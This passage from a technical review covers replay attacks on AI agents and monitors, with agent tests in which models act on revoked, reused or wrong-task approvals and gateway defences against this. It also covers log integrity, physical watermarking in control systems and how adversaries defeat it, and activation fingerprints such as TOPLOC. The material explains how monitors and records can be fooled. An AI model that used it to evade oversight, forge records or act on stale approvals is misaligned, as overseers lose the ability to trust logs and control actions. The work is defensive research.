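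A model that detects a wrong name in an approval may still miss other problems with it. In the file-sharing trials of the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max never acted on an approval for a different file. When Zhi and colleagues extended one setting to 30 trials, it did so in only about 7% of them. But it failed in every trial when the approval was for the right file but had been revoked, had already been used or was out of order. All eight models took these three tests in three frameworks, for 24 combinations per test. With revoked approvals, 22 of the 24 combinations failed every time, so even Claude Opus 5 must have done so in at least one framework. With already used and out-of-order approvals, 21 of 24 each failed every time.

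The wording of the tasks may have raised these rates. Zhi and colleagues print the instructions for one email case, in which the user asks the agent to verify attachment B but says it may act on an approved object already visible in the session if that check is still in progress. An agent that then sent attachment A arguably did what the user allowed. If the other scenarios contain similar permission, the rates show how agents behave when they may rely on whatever evidence is available. Stricter instructions could then produce fewer errors.

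### Showing the model a record's age

Zhi and colleagues tested a simple remedy with GPT-5.5 in the file-sharing scenario, which was to show the model each result's age and let it judge. They added three fields to the replayed approval: its age, a label for the period it came from and a version number for the state it described. The fields made no difference with new and moderately old approvals, and the agent acted wrongly in all ten trials. With very old approvals, the fields lowered the error rate from 1.0 to 0.60.

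An explicit notice worked better. The error rate stayed at 1.0 when the file's state had changed but nobody had announced a revocation, and fell to 0.20 when the model was shown that the earlier authorization no longer applied. In one of the remaining failures, the model shared the file without mentioning the revocation. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so the true values are uncertain. For example, six errors in ten trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. But the remaining errors show that a model may read a correct warning and still act on the record. Zhi and colleagues therefore moved the decision out of the model.

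### Call identifiers, one-shot tickets and state epochs

They tested three defences, all in the gateway, the program through which the agent's tool calls pass. The model's instructions stayed the same.

Call-identifier binding works on results as they come in:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the gateway records an identifier for that call as pending.
2. The result comes back with the identifier of the call that produced it.
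3. The gateway shows the result to the agent only if the two match.

A replayed approval has the identifier of an older call, so the agent never sees it.

One-shot tickets let the agent read the replayed result but control what it can do next:

1. Each verification result comes with a ticket, valid for one session and one use.
2. When the agent tries to change something, it has to present a ticket.
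3. The gateway checks that the ticket belongs to this session and that nobody has used it, then marks it as used and allows the action.

A replayed result brings a ticket from another session or one that the agent has already spent, so the gateway refuses the action.

World-state epochs are version numbers for objects, unlike the epochs in remote attestation, which are periods of time:

1. The gateway keeps a number for each object and raises it whenever someone revokes an approval, completes an action or cancels one.
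2. Each result includes the number that applied when the tool produced it.
3. When the agent acts on the result, the gateway compares that number with the current one.

If a manager approves sharing a report at version 4 and a revocation then raises the report to version 5, an action based on that approval fails.

Zhi and colleagues tested each defence with GPT-5.5 on wrong-task replay in email and on all four failure types in file sharing. Without a defence, error rates in these five settings ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, and each defence reduced them all to zero. With tickets and epochs, the agent still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the gateway blocked every attempt. In a second phase, with the replay switched off, the agent requested a new verification and completed a legitimate action under every defence.

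They also tried a simpler check that compares only the name of the object in the result with the name in the task. It stopped approvals for the wrong file but not duplicates, because the names match both times when the same report is shared twice. The duplicate error rate was 1.0. The check also let the forbidden action through in every trial with stale or out-of-order approvals.

The three successful defences would probably perform differently in cases outside these tests. A call identifier shows that a result answers the agent's own call, but the agent may then work for an hour while the facts change, and only an epoch check at the time of action would detect that. An unused ticket could remain valid after access is revoked unless the gateway also cancels tickets. Epochs work only if every change is reported to the gateway. If an administrator revokes access in a separate console that does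 not report to the gateway, the version number stays at 4.

### A flaw that mixed up clients' responses

Call identifiers also have to be unique across all clients that share a server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its messages carry numbers so that a client can match responses to requests. Each client chooses its own numbers, so two clients can both be waiting for a response to request 7. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-25536) in the protocol's TypeScript development kit. If a server reused one connection object for several clients and two of them used the same message number, a response could go to the wrong client.

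Debian's *CVE-2026-25536* lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and 1.26.0 as the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 (high). According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), the flaw also affected the mcp-handler package, which accepted the faulty versions, so simultaneous requests from different clients could share login context and tool results.

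A response misdirected by such a collision had a number that the receiving client was expecting, so a gateway that matched only these numbers would have accepted it. The check needs an identifier that no other client can have, such as a long random value or the message number combined with a session name. Because of the flaw, a monitor would have filed a real tool result under another client's session, even with no attacker involved.

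### Restored checkpoints

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state after a crash or try a different approach. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the agent's memory but cannot undo its actions elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 under a random reference number. The agent then calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again but generates a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check misses the second payment and Bob receives $1,000.

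Banks and other services usually recognize a retry because ordinary programs repeat the identical request. Language models often don't repeat it exactly, even at settings meant to make them deterministic, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. In the experiment, with simulated services and the model Qwen3-32B, all ten trials with a restored checkpoint led to duplicate payments, compared with none of the ten trials without one.

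A used permission can become valid again in the same way. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval, then directs it to delete another customer's data. When the server checked only the approval's signature, both attempts at reuse succeeded. When it kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The same thing has happened in production software. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a snapshot was restored.

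So the list of spent tickets, the logs and the logs' counters must all be stored where restoring a checkpoint cannot change them. If the log were part of the checkpoint, the restoration would erase the entry for Bob's first payment, and the next entry would take its number. The monitor would then see one payment and no gap in the numbering.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. They proposed a proxy that would record irreversible actions and use a language model to compare later calls with them, but had not built it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) formally specifies correct behaviour after a restart, tests five frameworks and provides a working repair.

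### From agents to monitors

ReplayBench measures what agents do with misplaced results but does not test monitors that read them, so its error rates are not estimates of how often a monitor would miss a replay.

A reasoning or telemetry monitor may have similar weaknesses, because it is often a language model too and depends on the runtime to supply the right text. Skill at spotting hostile text may not help it much. In a comparison by Zhi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 resisted every malicious instruction added to a tool result, but still acted on the unmodified result from the wrong task in 60% to 100% of trials. A genuine record contains nothing suspicious, so a monitor that looks for suspicious content would have the same difficulty.

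A monitor may be more sceptical than an agent that has permission to use earlier approvals, because it has no task to finish and is instructed to look for problems. It may also see more. Given both the request to cancel order 2941 and the cancellation of order 1837, a competent reader model should notice the contradiction. A repeated approval for the correct report would be much harder to spot, since every name in the transcript would match.

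The defences carry over better than the error rates because the gateway compares values without interpreting text. However, a monitor that reads a log the next day has no pending call to compare with. The log must therefore preserve the call and result identifiers, the session, and the object's version at both the check and the action. Ordinary software can then repeat the comparison before anything reaches the reader model. Tickets have no direct equivalent because reading a record changes nothing. The closest is a counter that lets the monitor accept each record only once.

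### Who writes the record

All these comparisons assume that the identifiers in the log are correct, which depends on who wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that by default the agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. Agents often record approvals of their own actions as well. If an agent can write "manager approved" into the log, the entry is evidence only that the agent wrote it.

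If the runtime writes and signs the entries, the agent loses this power. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, a trusted core program, the kernel, holds the signing key, and the agent can only request signatures. The paper concludes that a valid entry proves the named agent performed the action, unless someone compromised the kernel. This protects against a misbehaving model, but the company that operates the agent usually controls the runtime too.

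The service that receives an agent's request could also produce the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service signs a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner finds the receipts through a hash of the authorization token that the agent presented. If every task had its own token, this hash would also tie each receipt to a task. A compromised agent or operator cannot forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key.

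On a laptop with a simulated public log, creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. But services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A dishonest service could also sign an old event again with a later time. The protocol treats receipts as the same event only if they agree in every important field, including the time to the nearest second, so it would count the copy as a new event. Some actions also have no outside recipient that could issue a receipt, such as when an agent deletes a file on the machine where it runs.

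### What AEX, NovaFabric and agent non-repudiation prove

People easily confuse several claims about a log. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) separates, among others, the claims that a record is unaltered, that it existed at a certain time, that it is in the declared order, and that a system captured the event. Three recent proposals cover different parts of this list.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme of the same name that covers a single exchange with a language model over the internet. The provider, or another party that the client trusts, hashes the request and the answer and signs the two hashes together. If someone substitutes the answer to a different request, the check will fail because the request hash won't match. But identical requests have identical hashes unless the client adds a nonce, which is optional. An old answer to "run the tests and summarize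 the result" could pass as the answer to today's identical request. Clients can also exclude fields from the hash so that intermediaries may change them. If a client excludes the session number, that number no longer ties the answer to its session. AEX does not prove which model produced the answer or whether the provider added a hidden prompt.

NovaFabric collects the model calls, tool calls and other events from a whole agent session into one package, then adds a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in an append-only log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports tests in which verification rejected all three kinds of tampering attempted. The system recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call, but only 65% of all the evidence the ten test scenarios required, because it does not yet capture some types of event. The guarantees hold only if events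 are captured honestly and the key holder is honest.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define agent non-repudiation in a way that several mechanisms could satisfy. A rule designates which actions must be on record, such as tool calls and file writes. For each one, the log must contain an entry that records which agent acted, the inputs and outputs, and where the action came in the session's order. It must be impossible for anyone, including the operator, to change these details later without detection. The log must also be complete by construction, meaning that no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the log. Their tool, K-Veritas, places a recording program where the agent calls its tools, and a separate service holds the signing key. Like other software-only recorders, it cannot protect against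 someone who controls the operating system.

The table applies these published guarantees to four faults.

| Fault | AEX | NovaFabric | Agent non-repudiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps in the answer to a different request | Detected | Detected if the swap comes after sealing | Detected if the swap comes after logging |
| A cache returns an old answer to an identical request | Detected if the client used a new nonce | Recorded as received | Recorded as received |
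| Someone deletes an entry after the session | Outside its scope | Detected | Detected |
| An action takes place without an entry | Outside its scope | Not detected | Ruled out, if nobody can bypass the recorder |

NovaFabric and K-Veritas differ most in what happens when recording fails. NovaFabric never delays the agent, so it drops or summarizes events if its local storage fills up. A system that meets Keita and Homan's definition has to hold back each action until its entry is in the log. Waiting makes missing entries less likely, but a fault in the logging software can stop the agent's work.

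None of these records proves that a person wanted the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key holder signed from proof that a human understood and intended the result. The paper treats the second kind of proof as an open problem, because a model's unpredictable choices come between the goal a person approves and the command the agent runs.

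### Missing records

A signature protects the records that exist, so deleting a record along with its signature leaves nothing to fail a check. A hash chain makes deletions visible. Each entry e_i gets a hash that also covers the one before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ e_i)

Suppose a log has five entries and someone removes the third. Entry 4's hash covers h_3, which a verifier can no longer compute from the remaining entries, so the check fails at entry 4. Changing or reordering entries also makes the check fail. The number i is a sequence counter, so a gap also shows how many entries are missing.

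A chain alone doesn't reveal that entries were removed from its end. If someone removes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain. For streamed answers, which arrive in pieces, AEX chains the pieces and requires a final signature on the last one. Intermediate signatures can cover the number of pieces so far, so a client can distinguish an answer that broke off after a verified beginning from one with no verified part. K-Veritas closes each agent session with a signed seal. For a log that never ends, the operator could send the latest hash to an outside party every minute, so that only entries from the last minute could be removed undetected.

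Publishing hashes also guards against a dishonest operator. An operator who holds the key can delete an entry, recalculate every later hash and sign the new chain, which will be internally consistent. Only someone who kept one of the replaced hashes can tell that the history has changed.

Figuera notes that a public log can prove it contains a particular receipt without proving it has returned every receipt for a token. If it holds twenty and returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. The owner could download the whole log, use several independent logs, or require a signed statement that the answer is complete. Services could also number the receipts they issue for each token, though Figuera's format doesn't require this. A gap in the numbers would reveal a receipt missing from the middle of the series, but the owner wouldn't notice if the last one were missing, or any from a service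 they don't know about.

Chains and counters don't help if an action was never recorded. If an agent sends a file without going through the recorder, the next recorded action takes the number the transfer would have had, so the sequence has no gap. The recorder's position also limits how much detail the log contains. If an agent runs a script that contacts fifty servers, a recorder at the tool boundary may log only one command. Completeness by construction therefore depends on closing every other route, for example by blocking network access except through the gateway, or on comparing the log with an independent observation.

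*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* considers what an auditor can conclude from a log that may omit actions but contains no invented ones. Suppose a company claims that its agent never acted without a permit, and the auditor has a complete list of permits that the company cannot alter. One logged action without a permit refutes the claim, but a log in which every action has a permit cannot confirm it, because the agent may have taken an unpermitted action that was not logged. Likewise, the log alone can support a telemetry monitor's alert about a real entry, but a report that nothing went wrong also needs evidence that the log is complete.

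## Random test signals in control systems, and what defeats them

Signatures and hash chains protect a record from the moment a program creates it. They don't help if the false reading enters earlier, as it did when the probe received stored activations. Control engineers have developed a check that begins at the physical process itself. They add a small secret random signal to the commands that a controller sends to the process, then test whether the sensor readings respond to it. A recording contains responses to old random values, so it doesn't fit the current ones. Mo and Sinopoli proposed the method in 2009, and engineers now call the added signal a physical watermark. (Watermarks in AI-written text are a separate technique.)

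The method was a response to an attacker who has good access but doesn't know the equations that govern the process, only that it should be in a steady state. An abstract of the work in the *TRUST Security Seminar* of CITRIS, a University of California research institute, compares the attack to intruders replaying security video while they work.

### How a controller predicts the next reading

Engineers call the process under control the plant. The standard model, set out by Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the method, is linear:

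x_(k+1) = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

y_k = C x_k + v_k

Here x_k is the state of the plant at step k, u_k is the command and y_k is the sensor reading. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how commands change it, and C how sensors measure it. Random noise enters the plant as w_k and the sensors as v_k.

A water tank with one pump and one sensor is simple enough to work through by hand. Let x_k be the water level relative to its target, and let A, B and C all equal 1. The level at the next step is then the current level, plus what the pump adds or removes, plus a random inflow. Suppose the inflow has variance 1/9 and the sensor noise 2/3.

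The controller never observes the true level, so it relies on a Kalman filter, a program that combines predictions with noisy readings. Each step goes as follows:

1. The filter has a prediction p_k for the next reading.
2. The sensor returns y_k, and the filter computes the residual, r_k = y_k − p_k.
3. The filter corrects its estimate of the level by a third of the residual: e_k = p_k + r_k/3. For these noise levels, one third is the best fraction.
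4. The controller sets the pump to remove a quarter of the estimated deviation: u_k = −e_k/4.
5. The filter predicts the next reading: p_(k+1) = e_k + u_k.

If the prediction is 1 and the reading is 1.6, the residual is 0.6, the estimate is 1.2, the pump command is −0.3 and the next prediction is 0.9. Putting the steps together gives a single rule:

p_(k+1) = 0.5 p_k + 0.25 y_k

In normal operation the residuals are independent of one another and have mean 0 and, in this example, variance 1. The usual alarm adds up the squares of the last T residuals:

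g_k = r²_(k−T+1) + … + r²_k

If the variance of the prediction errors isn't 1, the alarm divides each squared error by it. The sum over T errors has a chi-square distribution with T degrees of freedom, so its average is T, and the operator can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. A leak or a broken sensor makes the predictions worse, which increases the squared errors and makes an alarm more likely.

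### Why a recording passes

Suppose an intruder records the readings for an hour. Later the intruder drains the tank and feeds the recorded readings y'_k to the controller. Let p'_k be the predictions that the filter made when those readings were new. The old and new predictions follow the same rule and use the same readings:

p'_(k+1) = 0.5 p'_k + 0.25 y'_k

p_(k+1) = 0.5 p_k + 0.25 y'_k

Subtracting one from the other removes the readings. The difference d_k = p_k − p'_k therefore obeys d_(k+1) = 0.5 d_k, and halves at every step. If the predictions are 2 units apart when the replay begins, they are 0.002 apart ten steps later. The residual during the attack is

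r_k = y'_k − p_k = r'_k − d_k

where r'_k is the residual from the time of the recording. Once d_k has faded, the alarm receives the old residuals again, and those were normal. The true level appears nowhere in these equations, so the intruder can empty the tank without affecting the alarm.

In a larger plant, the matrix F = (A + BL)(I − KC) replaces the factor 0.5. L is the controller's rule for turning estimates into commands, K is the filter's correction and I is the identity matrix. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, if F is stable, meaning that its effects fade over time, the alarm rate during a replay falls back to the ordinary false-alarm rate. If F is unstable, the chance of detection approaches 1 even without a watermark. F can be unstable even in a plant that normally runs well, because live readings respond to the controller's corrections and a recording does not. In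 a plant with one level and one sensor, such as the tank, a working controller always produces a factor whose effects fade.

### Adding the secret signal

The operator now adds a random number m_k to each pump command. The numbers have mean 0 and variance 0.1, and the operator draws a new one at every step. Since the filter receives the full command, the prediction rule becomes

p_(k+1) = 0.5 p_k + 0.25 y_k + m_k

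In normal operation the water responds to m_k as predicted, so the residuals don't change. During a replay the readings contain responses to the old numbers m'_k, while the predictions contain the new ones. The difference between the predictions now obeys

d_(k+1) = 0.5 d_k + m_k − m'_k

and no longer fades, because every step adds a new mismatch. To find its long-run variance D, assume that the old and new watermarks are independent of each other, of their own earlier values and of all the noise. Independent variances add up, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four:

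D = 0.25 D + 0.1 + 0.1

So D = 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267, and the average squared residual rises from 1 to 1.267. Half of the rise comes from responses that the filter predicted but that were absent, and half from old responses that it did not predict.

The 2009 theorem extends this result to any number of sensors. The average normalized square of the residuals rises by 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CS), where P is the normal covariance of the residuals and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S solves S = F S Fᵀ + B Q Bᵀ, where Q is the watermark's covariance. For the tank, S = 0.1/(1 − 0.25) = 0.133, and doubling it gives a rise of 0.267.

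### Disturbance, delay and false alarms

A rise of 27% is easy to miss in a few noisy readings. The table shows the effect of the window length T, with the threshold set so that 1% of windows in normal operation exceed it.

| Window T | Average sum, normal | Average sum, replay | Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm during replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.7 | 23.2 | About 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 126.7 | 135.8 | About 29% |
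| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,266.7 | 1,107.0 | Over 99% |

The last column applies once the window contains only replayed readings. Its figures are calculated as if successive residuals were independent, which isn't quite true during a replay because each random number affects several later predictions. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is only about 0.1, so accounting for it hardly changes the figures.

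The long window detects the replay almost every time, but it reacts more slowly. At one reading per second, it takes nearly 17 minutes to fill, though an alarm will often come sooner. Each replayed reading raises the sum by 0.267 on average, and the threshold is 107 above normal, so the average sum reaches the threshold after about 400 replayed readings, or just under seven minutes. An attack that does its damage in one minute would usually succeed.

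With the short window, the operator could lower the threshold until 10% of normal windows caused a false alarm, but the chance of detecting a replay would still be only about 25%. Raising the watermark's variance from 0.1 to 0.5 works better, increasing the short window's chance of detection from 5% to about 44% at the original 1% false-alarm rate. But the watermark also disturbs the water level. The level's variance around its target is 0.48 without a watermark, 0.70 with the weaker one and 1.62 with the stronger one.

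The loss of control performance and the rise in the alarm are both proportional to the watermark's covariance. Engineers can therefore set the largest loss they will accept and compute the watermark that produces the greatest rise. According to Liu and colleagues, at least one optimal watermark always puts all its randomness into a single combination of inputs. In a plant with four pumps, for example, one random number could drive all four in fixed proportions.

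### Looking for the watermark itself

The chi-square alarm uses only the size of the residuals, but the operator also knows each random number. In normal operation, a residual is uncorrelated with the random number m_k from the step before, because the prediction already accounts for that number. During a replay, the two are negatively correlated. If m_k is large and positive, the filter predicts a higher level, but the recording doesn't show the rise, so the residual is lower. In the tank, a replay changes the covariance from 0 to −0.1.

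Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, built a test that uses both the size and the correlation. At every step it updates a running score:

g_k = max(0, g_(k−1) + log(f_replay / f_normal))

The two values f are the probability densities of the current residual and the previous random number, with and without a replay. Normal data tend to push the score down to zero, and replayed data push it up. If N is the desired average number of steps between false alarms, the test raises an alarm when the score reaches log N. For large N, the average delay before detection is approximately

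delay ≈ log N / D_KL

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly the two distributions differ. For the tank with its watermark of 0.1, D_KL is about 0.056. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay is 6.9/0.056, or about 123 steps. A running test that ignored the correlation would have a divergence of only 0.015 and a delay of about 456 steps. False alarms are also cheap to reduce, since the delay depends on the logarithm of N. Allowing just one per million steps would only double the delay, to about 246.

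Naha and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks and found that the detection delay rose sharply when the watermark was weak. On another simulated plant, their test detected replays sooner than an earlier watermark test did, with the same loss of control performance.

Such tests offer limited guarantees. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) describes a theorem about two long-run averages, the covariance of the residuals and their correlation with the watermark. If both are normal over infinite time, the false part of the signal must have an average power of zero. An attacker who replays readings forever will therefore be detected eventually, but the theorem doesn't cover an attack that stops. The paper also extends the method to plants whose equations change over time, such as a moving vehicle, and tests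 it in simulation, but the operator still has to know the changes in advance.

### Marking the readings and learning the plant

*A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020) describes another design, which does not disturb the plant. The sensor readings pass through secret filters before transmission, and the controller reverses the filters on arrival, so normal operation stays the same. The filter settings change from time to time, so a recording made under old settings comes out distorted. In the simplest version, the sensor might multiply its readings by 1.2 on Monday and 0.8 on Thursday. A true reading of 50 would travel as 60 on Monday. If an intruder replayed that 60 on Thursday, the controller would divide it by 0.8 and get 75.

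A recording made under the current settings passes the check, so the settings have to change often enough for older recordings to fail. The method also protects only the path after the filter, so it may fail, as Naha and colleagues point out, if an attacker can reach the signal before the sensor marks it. A watermark in the commands doesn't have this weakness, since its effect passes through the plant before it reaches any sensor.

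Most designs assume that the operator already knows the matrices A, B and C that describe the plant. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*. Their algorithm sends random inputs into the plant, estimates its response from the readings, and adjusts the watermark and the alarm as the estimates improve. They proved that the watermark and alarm converge to the design for a fully known plant. But the plant must be stable and linear, and no attack may occur while the algorithm is learning. If an operator started it during a replay, it would learn the wrong response.

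The evidence for all these methods is mainly theorems and simulations. The survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson lists tests on real systems, more complicated plants and more intelligent attackers as future work.

### Adversaries who know the watermark

The method can fail because the equation for d_k contains the watermark only as the difference m_k − m'_k. If the two are equal, the new mismatch disappears and the alarm behaves as it did before the operator added the watermark. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) uses this to prove that the chi-square alarm cannot detect an adversary who estimates the watermark exactly and builds it into the false readings.

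The original scheme assumed an attacker who reads and replaces sensor messages. The adversary in the proof also reads the controller's commands and uses them to learn about the plant. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a simplified chemical plant with four inputs and four outputs, and recorded the share of the attack during which the alarm was above its threshold. The median share was more than 0.9 against the simpler attacker, but around 0.2 against the adversary who had estimated the watermark. Some detection remained, perhaps because the estimates weren't exact, though false alarms also count towards the share.

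Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked how much an attacker has to learn about a system. They mainly studied a plant with a single state, x_(k+1) = a x_k + u_k + w_k. The operator knows a, but the attacker has to estimate it by watching the states and commands for L steps. The attacker then takes over the plant and sends the controller readings from a simulation that uses the estimate, â, in place of a. The simulation receives the controller's live commands, so any watermark in them has the expected effect on the false readings.

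The operator can then notice only the error in â. Each false reading deviates from the operator's prediction by ordinary noise plus (â − a) times the previous reading. If s is the average square of the false readings, the variance of the deviations settles at

(normal variance) + s(â − a)²

Suppose the operator accepts any variance within δ of normal. In the long run, the attacker escapes detection if s(â − a)² is less than δ. With δ = 0.1 and s = 1, the attacker's estimate â only has to be within about 0.32 of the true value a.

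Khojasteh and colleagues proved that an attacker with a standard estimation method succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + δ/s)^(L/2)

For the same δ and s, this minimum is 23% after 20 steps of observation and 98% after 100. They also proved an upper limit that applies to every method of estimation. If the attacker initially knows only that a lies somewhere between −R and R, the average probability of success is at most

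(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δ/s))

where I is the number of bits of information about a that the observations reveal. With R = 10, the denominator is about 5. If the observations reveal a single bit, the attacker succeeds at most 40% of the time. When they reveal four bits or more, the limit is about 100% and no longer restricts the attacker.

These results depend partly on the operator's fixed tolerance, δ. An operator who kept collecting data could narrow δ and detect smaller errors. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore considered every possible test. They found that the time to detection is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the attacker's error. If the noise and the false readings both have an average square of 1, and the operator wants to be wrong less than 1% of the time, an error of 0.1 in â would take roughly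 1,400 steps to detect, and an error of 0.01 would take about 140,000. If the attacker has learned the plant perfectly, the false readings have the same distribution as real ones, so no test can tell them apart.

### Changing the watermark and hindering the learner

To make the watermark harder to estimate, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proposed switching between several random processes with different averages and variances. They tested three processes, switching every 7 or every 20 steps. In simulation, both versions caught the watermark-estimating adversary more often than the original scheme did, and switching every 7 steps worked better. The proof still applies to a switching watermark if the adversary knows it exactly, so the gain comes from the difficulty of tracking the changes. The same group later proposed a detector that also uses local controllers, and proved that it can detect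 all three types of adversary they had defined.

Another defense assumes that the adversary can read every command, and tries to keep the adversary from learning how the plant behaves. Khojasteh and colleagues added a random signal to the commands during normal operation so that anyone watching would learn the plant parameter *a* more slowly. In their simulations, attackers who had watched for the same length of time succeeded less often with the signal than without it, and least often with the strongest signal. But the signals had variances of 9 and 16, compared with 1 for the plant's own noise and only 0.1 for the watermark in the tank example. A badly designed signal can even help the attacker, because strong inputs may make the plant's response easier to measure. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore derived a condition under which a signal is certain to improve their upper limit.

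Faster detection also requires more energy in the commands. Rangi and colleagues proved, under some conditions on the controller, that halving the permitted detection time doubles the minimum energy of the commands. Halving the attacker's error quadruples it. The operator doesn't know when an attacker has finished learning, so the plant has to run with this extra energy all the time.

### What the method needs, and what a language model lacks

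Physical watermarking works only if the operator knows how the plant responds to the input, the input is secret, the system can tolerate the disturbance and the adversary cannot simulate the plant. All the papers above concern physical plants, so the comparison with language models is an inference from how the two kinds of system work.

A few numbers were enough to predict how the tank's readings would respond to a random command. No comparably short formula predicts how a language model's activations, written reasoning or tool calls respond to a small change in a prompt. But the model's operator has its complete weights and can compute the activations for a given text by running the model again.

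In a plant, a random input can stay secret from an attacker who can access the sensors but not the commands. A language model processes its input, which usually also passes through a runtime that may log it, so the model and whoever controls the runtime can read a random input as soon as it arrives. An intruder who has only an old recording, however, could not have known today's random input when the recording was made.

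A pump can run slightly faster or slower without spoiling the product. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because it consists of separate tokens, and one extra word in a prompt can alter an answer or a command. An operator could make small random changes to the activations instead, but would have to show that they don't affect the model's work.

AI models differ from physical plants most in how easily an adversary can simulate them. An attacker has to learn how a centrifuge hall behaves by observing it, whereas a model's weights can be copied exactly. Anyone with the weights, the current input and enough computing power can produce the right activations for almost any challenge. This corresponds to the case of an attacker who has learned the plant perfectly, which no test can detect. The company that runs a model always has its weights, and anyone can download the weights of an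 open-weight model. A random input could still expose a software fault that repeats old data, or an intruder who has a recording but no copy of the model.

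## Challenging and recomputing activations

A verifier with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on the same text and compare the resulting activations with those the provider reported. If the two clearly differ, the reported activations don't belong to that text. This check would have exposed the intruder who fed a probe with activations saved from an hour of email drafting, because the malware request would have produced quite different activations.

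Recomputation takes less work than the original run. A model generates a reply one token at a time, with each token requiring a separate pass through its layers. The verifier already has the finished reply, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, called prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put prefill throughput at three to five times that of generation.

Recomputed activations rarely match the provider's exactly, even if the provider is honest. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the graphics processor (GPU), the serving software and the number of other requests at that moment. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of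 "yes" was 0.38 on one combination of GPU and software, 0.50 on another and 0.56 on a third. A verifier therefore needs a way to measure the difference and a limit on how much to accept.

### TOPLOC and the largest activations

An ordinary hash is useless here, because a change in the last digit of one activation produces a completely different hash. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. They found that rounding disturbs large activations much less than small ones, so their method keeps only the largest. Once every 32 tokens, the provider does the following:

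1. It takes the hidden state from the model's last layer and finds the 128 activations with the largest magnitudes.
2. It treats each one as a point, with the activation's place in the list as x and its value as y.
3. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores the coefficients.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to store each activation's place separately. Suppose it kept only two activations, number 3 with the value 10 and number 5 with the value 16. The line y = 3x + 1 passes through both points, so the coefficients 3 and 1 replace four numbers. The real scheme applies this idea to 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, while the full hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B would take 8,192 bytes per token.

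The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations and enters their positions into the polynomial. If activation 5 was also among the provider's largest, the polynomial returns the provider's value, 16. Otherwise it returns an arbitrary number. Computers store activations in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. The verifier counts how many exponents differ and compares the mantissas where the exponents match. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mean or median difference between the mantissas is above a limit.

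Ong and colleagues based these limits on honest runs, in which they generated text on one type of GPU and checked it on another, or did the same with different software for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. At most 28 exponents differed in these runs. At least 125 differed when the provider used a different model, and at least 67 when it secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every reply. The check accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. However, the margin was small when the provider ran the same model with 8-bit numbers, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single set of limits doesn't detect such minor changes.

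### Random projections

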